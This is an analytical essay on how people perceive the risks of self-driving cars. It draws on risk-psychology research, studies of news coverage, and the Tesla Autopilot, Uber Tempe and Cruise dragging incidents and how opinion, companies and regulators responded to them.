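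### Do people overestimate dramatic deaths?

The standard evidence on this comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group whose members they considered especially well informed, 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. For each pair, participants chose the more common cause in the United States and estimated how many times more common it was. These are some of the results:

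| Less common cause | More common cause | True ratio | Students who were right | League members who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Suicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| All accidents | Stroke | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Tornado | Asthma | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Botulism | Lightning | 52 | 37% | 45% |
| Diabetes | Motor vehicle accident | 1.4 | 99% | 96% |

In the last pair, nearly everyone chose correctly, but the students estimated, on average, that road accidents killed 356 times as many people as diabetes. Ordinary car crashes were therefore among the dangers people exaggerated. This is some evidence against the idea that the public overlooks familiar road deaths and notices only exotic ones.

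Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Among equally common causes, people also tended to overestimate sensational ones and underestimate quiet ones such as asthma and diabetes. Participants couldn't correct these errors even when told to avoid them.

The first pattern could make people overestimate deaths from driverless cars even without news coverage. Part of the pattern is probably noise, because a guess about a number close to zero can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

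The second pattern is less secure. Lichtenstein and colleagues did not statistically test the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested it in their American data from 1978 and in two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland. Dramatic deaths received more than their share of media coverage in all three, but people overestimated them only in the American data. When the three datasets were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of cause by about seven to one.

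Pachur found that people's estimates instead followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circles. Those deaths were also a somewhat better guide to the real frequencies than media coverage was. People seem able to discount examples that they know come from the news. The samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and the analysis compared rankings, which can miss subtler errors. Still, the study undermines the common claim that sensational coverage reliably inflates people's estimates of how often something happens.

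The result may apply less well to driverless cars. Nearly everyone knows people who have had cancer or a car accident, but most Americans have never ridden in a driverless car and probably know few people who regularly do, so they may have only the news to go on. Or they may notice that nobody they know has been harmed and conclude that the danger is small, though the polls show little evidence of that.

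### Fear without overestimation

People can know that something rarely kills and still consider it very risky. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters and students to estimate how many deaths different technologies and activities caused in an average year, and to rate how risky each was. Both groups gave nuclear power the lowest death estimate and the highest risk rating. Availability cannot have raised the risk rating by inflating the death estimate, because that estimate was low. Many participants worried about an exceptionally bad year.

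In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic explained such ratings with two groups of characteristics. *Dread* combines a lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. *Unfamiliarity* (Slovic called it "unknown risk") covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. The more a hazard evoked dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

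A driverless taxi is new, and its passengers can't steer or brake. People can also imagine a whole fleet failing at once, as Apollo Go's appeared to do in Wuhan. But a single crash usually harms only a few people, and everyone understands what a collision does. So driverless cars would probably score higher on unfamiliarity than on dread, and well below nuclear power on both.

Slovic also argued that people read accidents as signals. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public understands trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm because it may be a warning of worse to come. This reaction can be rational. We learn almost nothing new about human drivers from one more road death, but Waymo's record is still so short that one more fatal crash would noticeably change the estimate of its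 death rate.

Another explanation, which people often confuse with availability, is the *affect heuristic*, judging a thing's risks and benefits by whether one has a good or bad feeling about it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson found that the more beneficial people considered a technology, the less risky they tended to think it was. This relationship became stronger when participants had to answer quickly. Telling people only about a technology's benefits also tended to change how risky they thought it was.

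These explanations make different predictions about someone who has just read about a driverless crash:

- If availability is responsible, the reader's estimate of how often such crashes happen should rise.
- If dread or unfamiliarity is responsible, the reader may give an accurate estimate of the crash rate and still refuse to get in.
- If affect is responsible, the reader should also become less convinced of the cars' benefits, such as helping blind people to travel alone, although the crash has no bearing on them.

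Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann compared availability and affect in *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), the source of the Swiss data. Examples from people's social circles predicted their judgements best overall. Feelings mattered more to people's ratings of how risky something was, or of how much society should spend to prevent a death from it, than to their estimates of how many people it killed. Correcting someone's idea of the crash rate may therefore do little to reduce their fear.

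### Does it help to say that a case is unusual?

Companies often respond to a bad incident by calling it rare. *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, 1980) suggests that this does not help much. Participants read a vivid magazine account of a woman who had lived on welfare for many years and managed her life badly. The researchers told some of them that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was not. Both groups then thought less favourably of welfare recipients than people who hadn't read the account did, and it made little difference which description they had been given.

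One could defend these readers on the grounds that an unusual case can still show something about a system, such as how long it will keep paying one person. Similarly, footage of a Waymo entering a closed construction zone shows that the software can make that mistake, even if it rarely does.

The defence works less well for the second experiment, in which participants watched an interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal, then gave their opinion of prison guards in general. Those who had seen the humane guard thought better of guards in general than those who had seen the brutal one, even after the researchers had warned them that the guard they saw was not typical. A viewer who knows that a guard is unlike most others has little reason to draw conclusions about the rest.

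### Do stories beat statistics?

Statistics can persuade people more than stories do. Researchers have compared the two in dozens of experiments, typically by giving one group a message supported by a story and another group the same message supported by statistics. In *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (1997), Allen and Preiss pooled the experiments available at the time and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive. The correlation was about 0.1, so the choice of evidence explained about 1% of the variation in how far people were persuaded.

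Whether stories or statistics persuade more also depends on what researchers measure. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues pooled 15 studies in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (2015). Statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what they intended to do. The researchers suggested that beliefs and attitudes depend more on reasoning, and intentions more on emotion.

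*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), an analysis of 61 studies by Freling, Yang and colleagues, found that statistics were more influential when people had little emotional involvement in the issue, and anecdotes were more influential when emotions ran high. Emotions were more likely to run high if the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the participants themselves. A parent deciding whether to put a child in a robotaxi is therefore more likely to be swayed by an anecdote than a resident reading a city report on robotaxis and traffic.

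Most experiments of this kind measure reactions soon after people read the message, which may make statistics seem more persuasive than they are. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann gave participants information about products, either as a story about a single review or as a summary of many reviews. Over one day, the effect of the statistics on people's beliefs faded by 73%, compared with 32% for the stories. At those rates, a statistic must initially shift beliefs about two and a half times as much as a story to have the same effect a day later.

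Memory may best explain how a vivid case can outweigh a statistic in practice. Someone who reads both on Monday may give the statistic more weight, but by Tuesday they mostly remember the story. Product reviews are much less emotional than car crashes, though, so the gap in memory could be quite different for news.

### The identifiable victim effect

A crash victim can be identified, but nobody can say which people would have been hurt if human drivers had driven the same miles as Waymo's cars. Psychologists have long believed that this difference affects sympathy. The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to do more for one specific person than for a larger number of people known only as a statistic.

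The best-known demonstration is *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. Participants who had earned $5 by filling in a survey could donate some of it to Save the Children. In one experiment, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, which suggested that adding statistics to a story could weaken its appeal.

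Maier, Wong and Feldman's *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) repeated two of the experiments with about 1,000 participants, many more than the originals, and did not find the effect. People offered roughly the same amount whether they read about Rokia or the statistics, and combining the two made no clear difference. The replication isn't conclusive, because its participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original ones gave up real money. Lee and Feeley's earlier meta-analysis, *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016), found a very small average effect, with a correlation of 0.05, and Maier and colleagues found signs that publication bias had inflated it.

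The participants in the replication seem to have paid little attention to the number of victims. This could still put driverless cars at a disadvantage, because the argument for them is mostly about numbers. But it's a different problem from special sympathy for a named victim, and there is not enough evidence to blame that sympathy for the public's distrust of the cars.

### What to expect from news of a driverless crash

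These experiments suggest that news of a serious crash will affect people's willingness to ride more than it affects their estimate of the crash rate. Willingness to ride is an intention and involves a severe threat to oneself, so both of the more recent meta-analyses imply that a story would be persuasive. The crash should also stay in people's minds longer than any safety figure in the same article, and a company statement that the crash was very unusual will probably do little to offset its effect.

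However, a gap between belief and intention can't fully explain the polls. It could explain why people who accept that driverless cars crash less often would still refuse to ride in them, but most people think the average human driver is safer. They either haven't seen the statistics or have forgotten or rejected them.

This research may not fully apply to the debate over self-driving cars. Many of the participants were students, and none of the experiments described here was about driverless cars. Most of the experiments also compared a story and a statistic that supported the same conclusion, whereas in this debate the story usually suggests that the cars are dangerous and the statistic suggests that they're safe. The results don't show what people do when they have to choose between the two.

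These experiments also provide little evidence about repetition. A participant typically reads one message, but someone who follows the news may see a new robotaxi incident every week and the same injury statistic every few months. Vivid cases can also help the cars' reputation, such as a video of one swerving to avoid a child. If both kinds of footage circulate, the overall effect depends on how often people see each.

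Trust may matter more than any of this. In experiments, participants usually have little reason to doubt a researcher's statistics. But Waymo's injury figures come from a company that wants to sell rides, while a video seems to require no trust in anyone. Someone who finds the video more convincing may therefore be judging the source, and might respond quite differently to the same figures from an insurer.

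## Do failures get more attention than harm avoided?

People's memories of driverless cars depend on which events they hear about. A crash has a location, and often a victim and a video. When a driverless car avoids a crash that a human driver would have had, there is usually nothing to film. Even impartial reporters would therefore cover many failures and very few successes.

Harm avoided is visible only as a difference between two rates. By Waymo's benchmark, its cars have avoided about 841 injury crashes (1,023 expected minus 182 actual). Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the number avoided falls to about 513. The correction doesn't affect the 182 actual crashes, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt the number avoided but not that those crashes happened.

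### Do news reports track crashes?

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well news reports reflect actual collisions. They took the reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Crashes that an AI system prevented are not included. Members of the public submit articles through a web form and editors review them (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). The most active contributors are current or former editors, so the contents depend on what journalists cover and on what a small group of people notices.

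Between July 2014 and February 2025, the database had 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles and 565 articles about them. More than half of the months had no incidents. For comparison, the researchers used reports from California, where companies testing automated cars must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles about any collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. The researchers say the two series overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

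The *correlation* between the two monthly counts was r = 0.123, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that the counts have no tendency to rise and fall together. Squaring it gives 0.015, so collisions account for about 1.5% of the variation in news incidents. Because news might lag behind collisions, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The strongest correlation, with news two months behind, was 0.199 and still not statistically significant. With 85 months of data, the 95% confidence interval for the unshifted correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so there could be a modest relationship.

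The researchers also sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Given how often each phase appeared in each series, chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

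κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

This makes the news look slightly worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so none of its months could be in that phase, and only the other 39 months could have matched. A third of those did, compared with about a fifth by chance, which is still poor.

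The two records diverged most clearly when Cruise, which ran one of the two largest fleets, suspended its service in October 2023. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and that number fell to almost none. The count in the news database rose slightly, but not significantly, and Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to the burst of media coverage. Someone relying on that database could have concluded that the danger was growing.

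### What happened when the researchers counted miles

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period covered by mileage data, the database had 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million automated miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Over 48 months, the rate fell by about 1.1, which is large compared with the average of 1.67.

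The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, random variation would produce a trend at least this steep in about 27% of samples. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than greater risk, explains the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that explanation, but also with a slight rise in the rate.

The incidents and the miles also differ in scope. The miles were all driven in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The incidents also include Tesla crashes, in which a human was supposed to be supervising, and a 2017 case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. The news series and the collision reports would therefore differ somewhat even if journalists covered every collision in California.

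The mileage looks incomplete too. According to IIHS, Waymo alone had driven about 21 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of 2024. That would leave very little of the 23.4 million for Cruise, Zoox and all the testing with human supervisors, so the testing reports probably omit much of Waymo's paid service. Because that service was growing, the true rate may have fallen faster than the study found.

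The comparison also depends on severity. Companies must report minor collisions, which editors can reasonably ignore. News reports could therefore be a fairly good guide to the number of serious collisions even if they are a poor guide to the total. The database can't settle this, because its severity ratings put no self-driving incident in the top category, even though some of the crashes were fatal.

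Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about expert readers. Using only the articles, they worked out when Waymo and Cruise began having incidents in California and when Cruise left. They say this identified two of the important shifts in the collision data, but they had also analysed that data, so the test was not blind.

### A safer fleet can produce more bad news

Even if news reports tracked crashes perfectly, they would mislead a reader who ignored mileage. The number of stories about a fleet's crashes is roughly

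stories = miles × crashes per mile × share of crashes that journalists cover.

If a fleet's crash rate halves while its mileage grows fourfold, it has twice as many crashes (4 × ½ = 2). If journalists keep covering one crash in five, the number of stories also doubles. The table assumes that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 50 million | 200 million |
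| Injury crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Injury crashes | 50 | 100 |
| News stories | 10 | 20 |
| Crashes human drivers would have had | 200 | 800 |
| Crashes avoided | 150 | 700 |

Readers see twice as many stories, while the number of avoided crashes more than quadruples. The number of stories would stay constant only if journalists covered just one crash in ten. The share they cover could fall that far as the cars become less of a novelty. It could also rise, because a larger fleet usually operates in more cities, and a city's first robotaxi crash is news there. A fall in coverage is just as hard to interpret, since journalists eventually stop writing about a fleet that no longer drives, even if it was dangerous.

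### News coverage and causes of death

Researchers have compared news coverage with harm for much longer for causes of death than for self-driving cars. Combs and Slovic (1979), quoted in *Charting Death*, found about three times as many newspaper articles about homicides as about all diseases. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long as those about deaths from diseases and accidents. By the death rates Lichtenstein and colleagues used, diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide. Per death, homicide therefore received nearly 280 times as many articles as disease.

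Lichtenstein and colleagues had found a similar pattern in newspaper reports. As Pachur recounts, 19 of the 41 causes of death they studied never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Newspapers reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common.

Ordinary road deaths can get heavy news coverage even though they are a familiar danger. *Relative risk in the news media* (Frost, Frank and Maibach, 1997) compared national print coverage with a year of American deaths. Motor vehicles received 1,280% of the text that their share of deaths would warrant, or about 13 times as much, while heart disease received 33% and tobacco 23%.

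Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, also found heavy coverage of motor vehicles, with nearly six times as many mentions a year as tobacco. The correlation between a cause's rank by deaths and its rank by mentions was −0.02, or practically none. Poor diet had the most mentions, however, so drama can't be the only thing that attracts coverage.

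Calvin Isch's *Death in the news*, a much larger study, used 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, but 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage, close to the 1.5% for self-driving vehicles. Articles about sensational risks tended to discuss government policy, while those about chronic illness tended to discuss what individuals could do.

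The most recent figures, from Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), cover 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News's website. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. Accidents caused 7.8% of the deaths and received a nearly proportionate 9.7% of the coverage in the *New York Times*. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics. Our World in Data counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times, to exclude passing references.

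Our World in Data does not argue that coverage should match deaths exactly. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so another such death is not news. Coverage misleads readers only if they treat the amount of it as a measure of how often something happens. It is unclear how many readers do this, since Pachur found that people's estimates of deaths did not consistently follow the distortions in the media.

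None of these studies compares news coverage of driverless crashes with coverage of crashes by human drivers, which would require counting articles per injury crash for each. The research on causes of death suggests that driverless crashes get far more articles each, because they are new and rare, but it can't be used to estimate how many more.

### How attention can feed on itself

Public attention can also generate more attention. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed an explanation for why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm. Information about an event passes through "amplification stations", such as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends, who select some of it, interpret it and pass on an altered version. The public's reaction then has further consequences, including lost sales, lawsuits and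 new rules, which can start the process again.

One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and less use of reactors worldwide.

The same process can make a danger seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues call this *attenuation*, with examples including smoking and driving without a seat belt. Attenuation might explain why many people accept more than 36,000 road deaths a year but worry about robotaxis. If so, a lack of news coverage is probably not the cause, because Frost and colleagues found that motor vehicles received a lot of it.

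Critics such as Steve Rayner and Arie Rip objected that the metaphor of amplification implies a true signal that society distorts, and that it draws attention mainly to exaggerated fears. Kasperson and colleagues explicitly reject the idea of a "true" risk separate from social experience. They also argue that public alarm can correct technical assessments that count only direct harm. More seriously, the theory allows for both amplification and attenuation, so almost any public reaction fits it afterwards. Its creators called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could predict anything.

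Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as a result. This suggests that people can amplify perceived risk without journalists.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the *availability cascade*, a chain reaction in which a belief seems more plausible the more people express it. Someone who knows little about robotaxis sees that the neighbours are worried and takes this as evidence of danger. When that person repeats the worry, the next person has more apparent evidence, although nobody has learned anything new about the cars. Concern for reputation can add to the effect, because a city councillor who thinks the cars are safe may prefer not to say so after a crash. The constant discussion also makes examples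 easier to recall.

Kuran and Sunstein also argued that campaigners deliberately start such cascades, and wanted to protect regulators from sudden surges of public demand. But a cascade can also favour a technology. People in the industry who doubt the technology may be the ones who keep quiet.

In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues criticised Sunstein's later work on fear. They argued that people's values strongly affect which dangers they take seriously, so alarm does not spread equally to everyone. They also argued that shielding regulators from the public would exclude the public's legitimate values as well as its mistakes. A cascade is also hard to identify without already knowing how dangerous something is, because rapidly spreading concern about a real defect would look much the same at first.

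The evidence on self-driving cars gives little support to a cascade that keeps growing. Abraham and colleagues report that news incidents rose sharply after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018, then returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. This is weak evidence, since none of the 17 crashes, regulatory decisions and other events they tested had a statistically significant effect. But YouGov's polls also give little sign of growing concern, since about the same share of Americans were worried about driverless cars in 2026 as in late 2024.

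### Distortions that favour the cars

Some kinds of attention make driverless cars look safer than they are. Companies choose which figures to announce, and a company with poor results can stay silent. People also tend to believe a statement more when they hear it several times, especially from different sources, as Kasperson and colleagues note. Ten articles reporting that Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes can look like ten confirmations, even if they all rely on the company's own analysis.

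Favourable videos can mislead as well. Viewers rarely see a crash being avoided, but they can when a video shows a Waymo braking for a child who runs into the road. The video shows an advantage over human drivers only if a human would have hit the child, and most drivers would probably have braked in time too. The company can also choose which footage from its own cameras to release. We can't say whether people see favourable or unfavourable clips more often without a count of both.

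Crash statistics also omit failures that don't cause a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation based on police reports, government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos. CNN found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly got in the way of emergency responders, entered construction zones, drove into flooded streets or failed to yield to pedestrians. City leaders in Austin said the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. In San Francisco, police often have to deal with stalled robotaxis, and many cars froze at once during a power cut.

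Self-driving cars can cause harm that is as hard to observe as the harm they prevent. If a stalled car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death does not appear in any crash rate. To decide whether the car was responsible, someone would have to estimate whether the patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived sooner. That requires the same kind of reasoning as estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had.

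Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half. A fraction of rides is more informative than a list of incidents, but human drivers also block ambulances and drive into floods, and we can't tell whether Waymo's cars are worse without knowing how often humans do so per mile. Arizona legislators proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, which would have provided systematic data on the cars at least. According to Maxwell, the bill did not advance.

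These omissions probably don't reverse the comparison of injuries. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, or 513 without its correction. To cancel out even the lower figure, other failures would need to have caused hundreds of injuries that the crash data missed. CNN's incidents are unlikely to have caused that many, since many were obstructions or close calls. The omissions could much more easily change the comparison of deaths. Human drivers would have been involved in only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, so two or three deaths from delayed emergency care would make a considerable difference. Maxwell mentions no such death, but the crash statistics wouldn't include one.

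## What have particular incidents done to opinion, companies and rules?

The amount of harm in an incident is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Tesla kept selling Autopilot after a driver died using it in 2016, while Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 over a crash that the victim survived. Part of the explanation is that people react to different things:

- An *unrepresentative event* can be shocking, but it barely changes what we should expect from the next million miles.
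- A *repeatable defect* is a fault in software that all the cars share, so it will probably cause trouble again when the same conditions return.
- A company's *dishonesty* casts doubt on everything else it reports, including the mileage and crash counts behind its safety figures.

One incident can involve all of these, and it may take years to find out which mattered most.

### The Autopilot death of 2016

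On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot engaged, drove under the trailer of a truck crossing the highway. The public learned of it on 30 June, when Tesla announced that NHTSA was investigating. Tesla said the death was the first in just over 130 million miles driven on Autopilot, compared with one death every 94 million miles on American roads overall.

One death is too few to compare Autopilot's death rate with the national average. The 95% confidence interval for Autopilot's rate runs from far below that average to about four times it. The national average also covers all roads, while drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

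The crash had no measurable effect on public opinion. AAA, the American motoring club, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Before the crash, 75% said yes (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). In early 2017, 78% did, which AAA described as unchanged (Gajanan, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, 2017).

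NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, was more critical of Tesla. It blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on Autopilot, but it also found that Tesla's design had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods.

Later events supported the NTSB. In March 2019 another Florida driver died when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. The 2016 crash had therefore revealed a repeatable defect, which Tesla's figure for deaths per mile did not rule out.

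### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. Gardner Business Media's *What Do People Know About Automated Vehicles?* calls hers the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle.

Early reports suggested that nobody could have avoided the crash. Tempe's police chief said avoiding it would have been difficult, and the police released dashcam footage in which Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness just before the impact. The footage was genuine but misleading. The NTSB later found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, for instance as a vehicle and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it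 failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever the car drove itself, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

Most of these faults would have affected any Uber test car that met someone crossing in the same way. Even apart from the faults, the death was some evidence against Uber's cars, which had driven roughly 3 million miles. A fleet with the national average death rate would have had about a 3% chance of a death over that distance. This figure overstates the evidence, because people make the calculation only for the company that had the crash. Waymo had driven about 5 million miles by then without killing anyone.

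Uber suspended its road tests, and Arizona's governor barred the company's self-driving cars from the state's roads. Uber resumed testing on a smaller scale, then sold its self-driving division in 2020. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### How much did opinion change in 2018?

AAA surveyed 1,014 adults by telephone in the first week of April 2018, according to techyes. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that 73% of drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017. Among Millennials, the share rose from 49% to 64%. A January 2019 survey of 1,008 adults by AAA (2019), with a margin of error of four points, found almost no recovery in trust.

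| AAA survey | Share of US drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |

If all the surveys had similar margins of error, a change of about six points would stand out from sampling error. The 10-point rise in fear between December 2017 and April 2018 is larger than that, but it followed a 15-point fall during 2017, which Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, describes as fears appearing to ease. Fear in April 2018 was still 5 points lower than in early 2017. If the December figure was unusually low, some of the rise was a return to normal.

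*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) is better suited to the question because its survey happened to be under way when Herzberg died. The online survey of American adults began about two weeks before the crash and ran until 30 April, collecting 1,409 responses. After the crash, people's general impression of automated vehicles, trust in them, acceptance of them and perception of their safety all fell significantly. The first three recovered after about a month, but perceived safety had not recovered when the survey ended.

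This may explain why AAA found so little recovery by January 2019. Being afraid to ride is closer to perceived safety than to a general impression of the technology. But the study covers only the first six weeks after the crash, so it can't show how long perceived safety stayed low.

The change was larger on social media. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, collected more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes of March 2018. The negative share of tweets about "self-driving" or "autonomous" technology rose from 14% to 46%. For tweets about Uber, the negative share rose from 19% to 30% and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

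Tweets are weaker evidence of public opinion than survey answers. A crash changes both what people think of self-driving cars and who tweets about them. Because there are so many tweets, researchers also classify them with software, which tends to score words like "killed" as negative even in a neutral news report.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of Herzberg's death on opinion. Five days later, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot crashed in California and killed its driver, and Claims Journal (2018) attributed AAA's result to both crashes. Penmetsa and colleagues deliberately studied the two together. News of both reached the whole country, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Other influences on opinion, such as company announcements, continued over the same weeks.

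Pollsters can avoid some of this by telling people about a crash during the survey. The polling company Morning Consult did so in 2021, in a survey quoted on an Ohio State University student page, *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*. After respondents heard about a series of Tesla crashes and the federal investigation into them, the share who trusted autonomous vehicles rose by one point, which was within the margin of error. But many had probably heard the news already, and reading a sentence in a survey is different from seeing a crash on television for a week.

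The long-term trend is also hard to attribute to any one crash. Self Drive News' *AAA Survey Shows Increasing Apprehension Toward Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that a later AAA survey found 68% of drivers afraid, up 13 points in a year, a bigger rise than in 2018. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined between 2019 and 2025 among drivers who knew something about automation. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways increased over the same years, so people were not growing warier of automated transport in general.

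### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at 21.7 mph and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructs what the robotaxi did, mainly from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

1. Before the first impact, the robotaxi accelerated while the woman was crossing in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.
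2. The software lost track of her when the other car hit her. It took about half a second to brake hard after she entered the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. Immediate braking would just have avoided the collision.
3. The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which Cruise had programmed the car to pull over.
4. The robotaxi set off again after 0.05 seconds, without waiting for advice from remote staff. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a wheel on her legs.

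Cruise kept its fleet running, citing its overall safety record and calling the crash an "extremely rare event". The sequence of events was rare, but the faults were less so, because any Cruise car that mistook a frontal collision for a side impact might have driven on with someone underneath. The investigators said a human driver would not be expected to make that mistake, and Koopman notes that a side camera had shown the woman's legs throughout.

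Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because of the many complaints about them blocking traffic. If so, the pressure to fix a well-publicised nuisance contributed to a far worse injury.

Some early news reports unfairly blamed Cruise's robotaxi for the entire collision. Cruise responded by showing journalists a video that stopped before the dragging. By then, at least 100 Cruise employees had been on an internal channel where colleagues described the dragging. Cruise played the full video to state and local officials but did not mention the dragging, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". State regulators apparently missed the dragging, possibly because of a poor internet connection. Cruise also left it out of its first two crash reports to NHTSA.

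California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not suspend Cruise's permits immediately after the crash. It later realised that the car had dragged the pedestrian, demanded the full video, began reviewing it on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October. Koopman argues that the DMV was reacting less to the crash itself than to feeling "duped" by Cruise.

The DMV's earlier treatment of Cruise supports that reading. In August 2023 a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The DMV limited the number of cars Cruise could run but let the service continue. The dragging was more serious, and the DMV cited both unsafe cars and misrepresentation as grounds for the suspension, so we can't be sure what it would have done if Cruise had been open from the start. But the DMV suspended Cruise only after learning what the company had left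 out, and the August case suggests that a smaller restriction was available.

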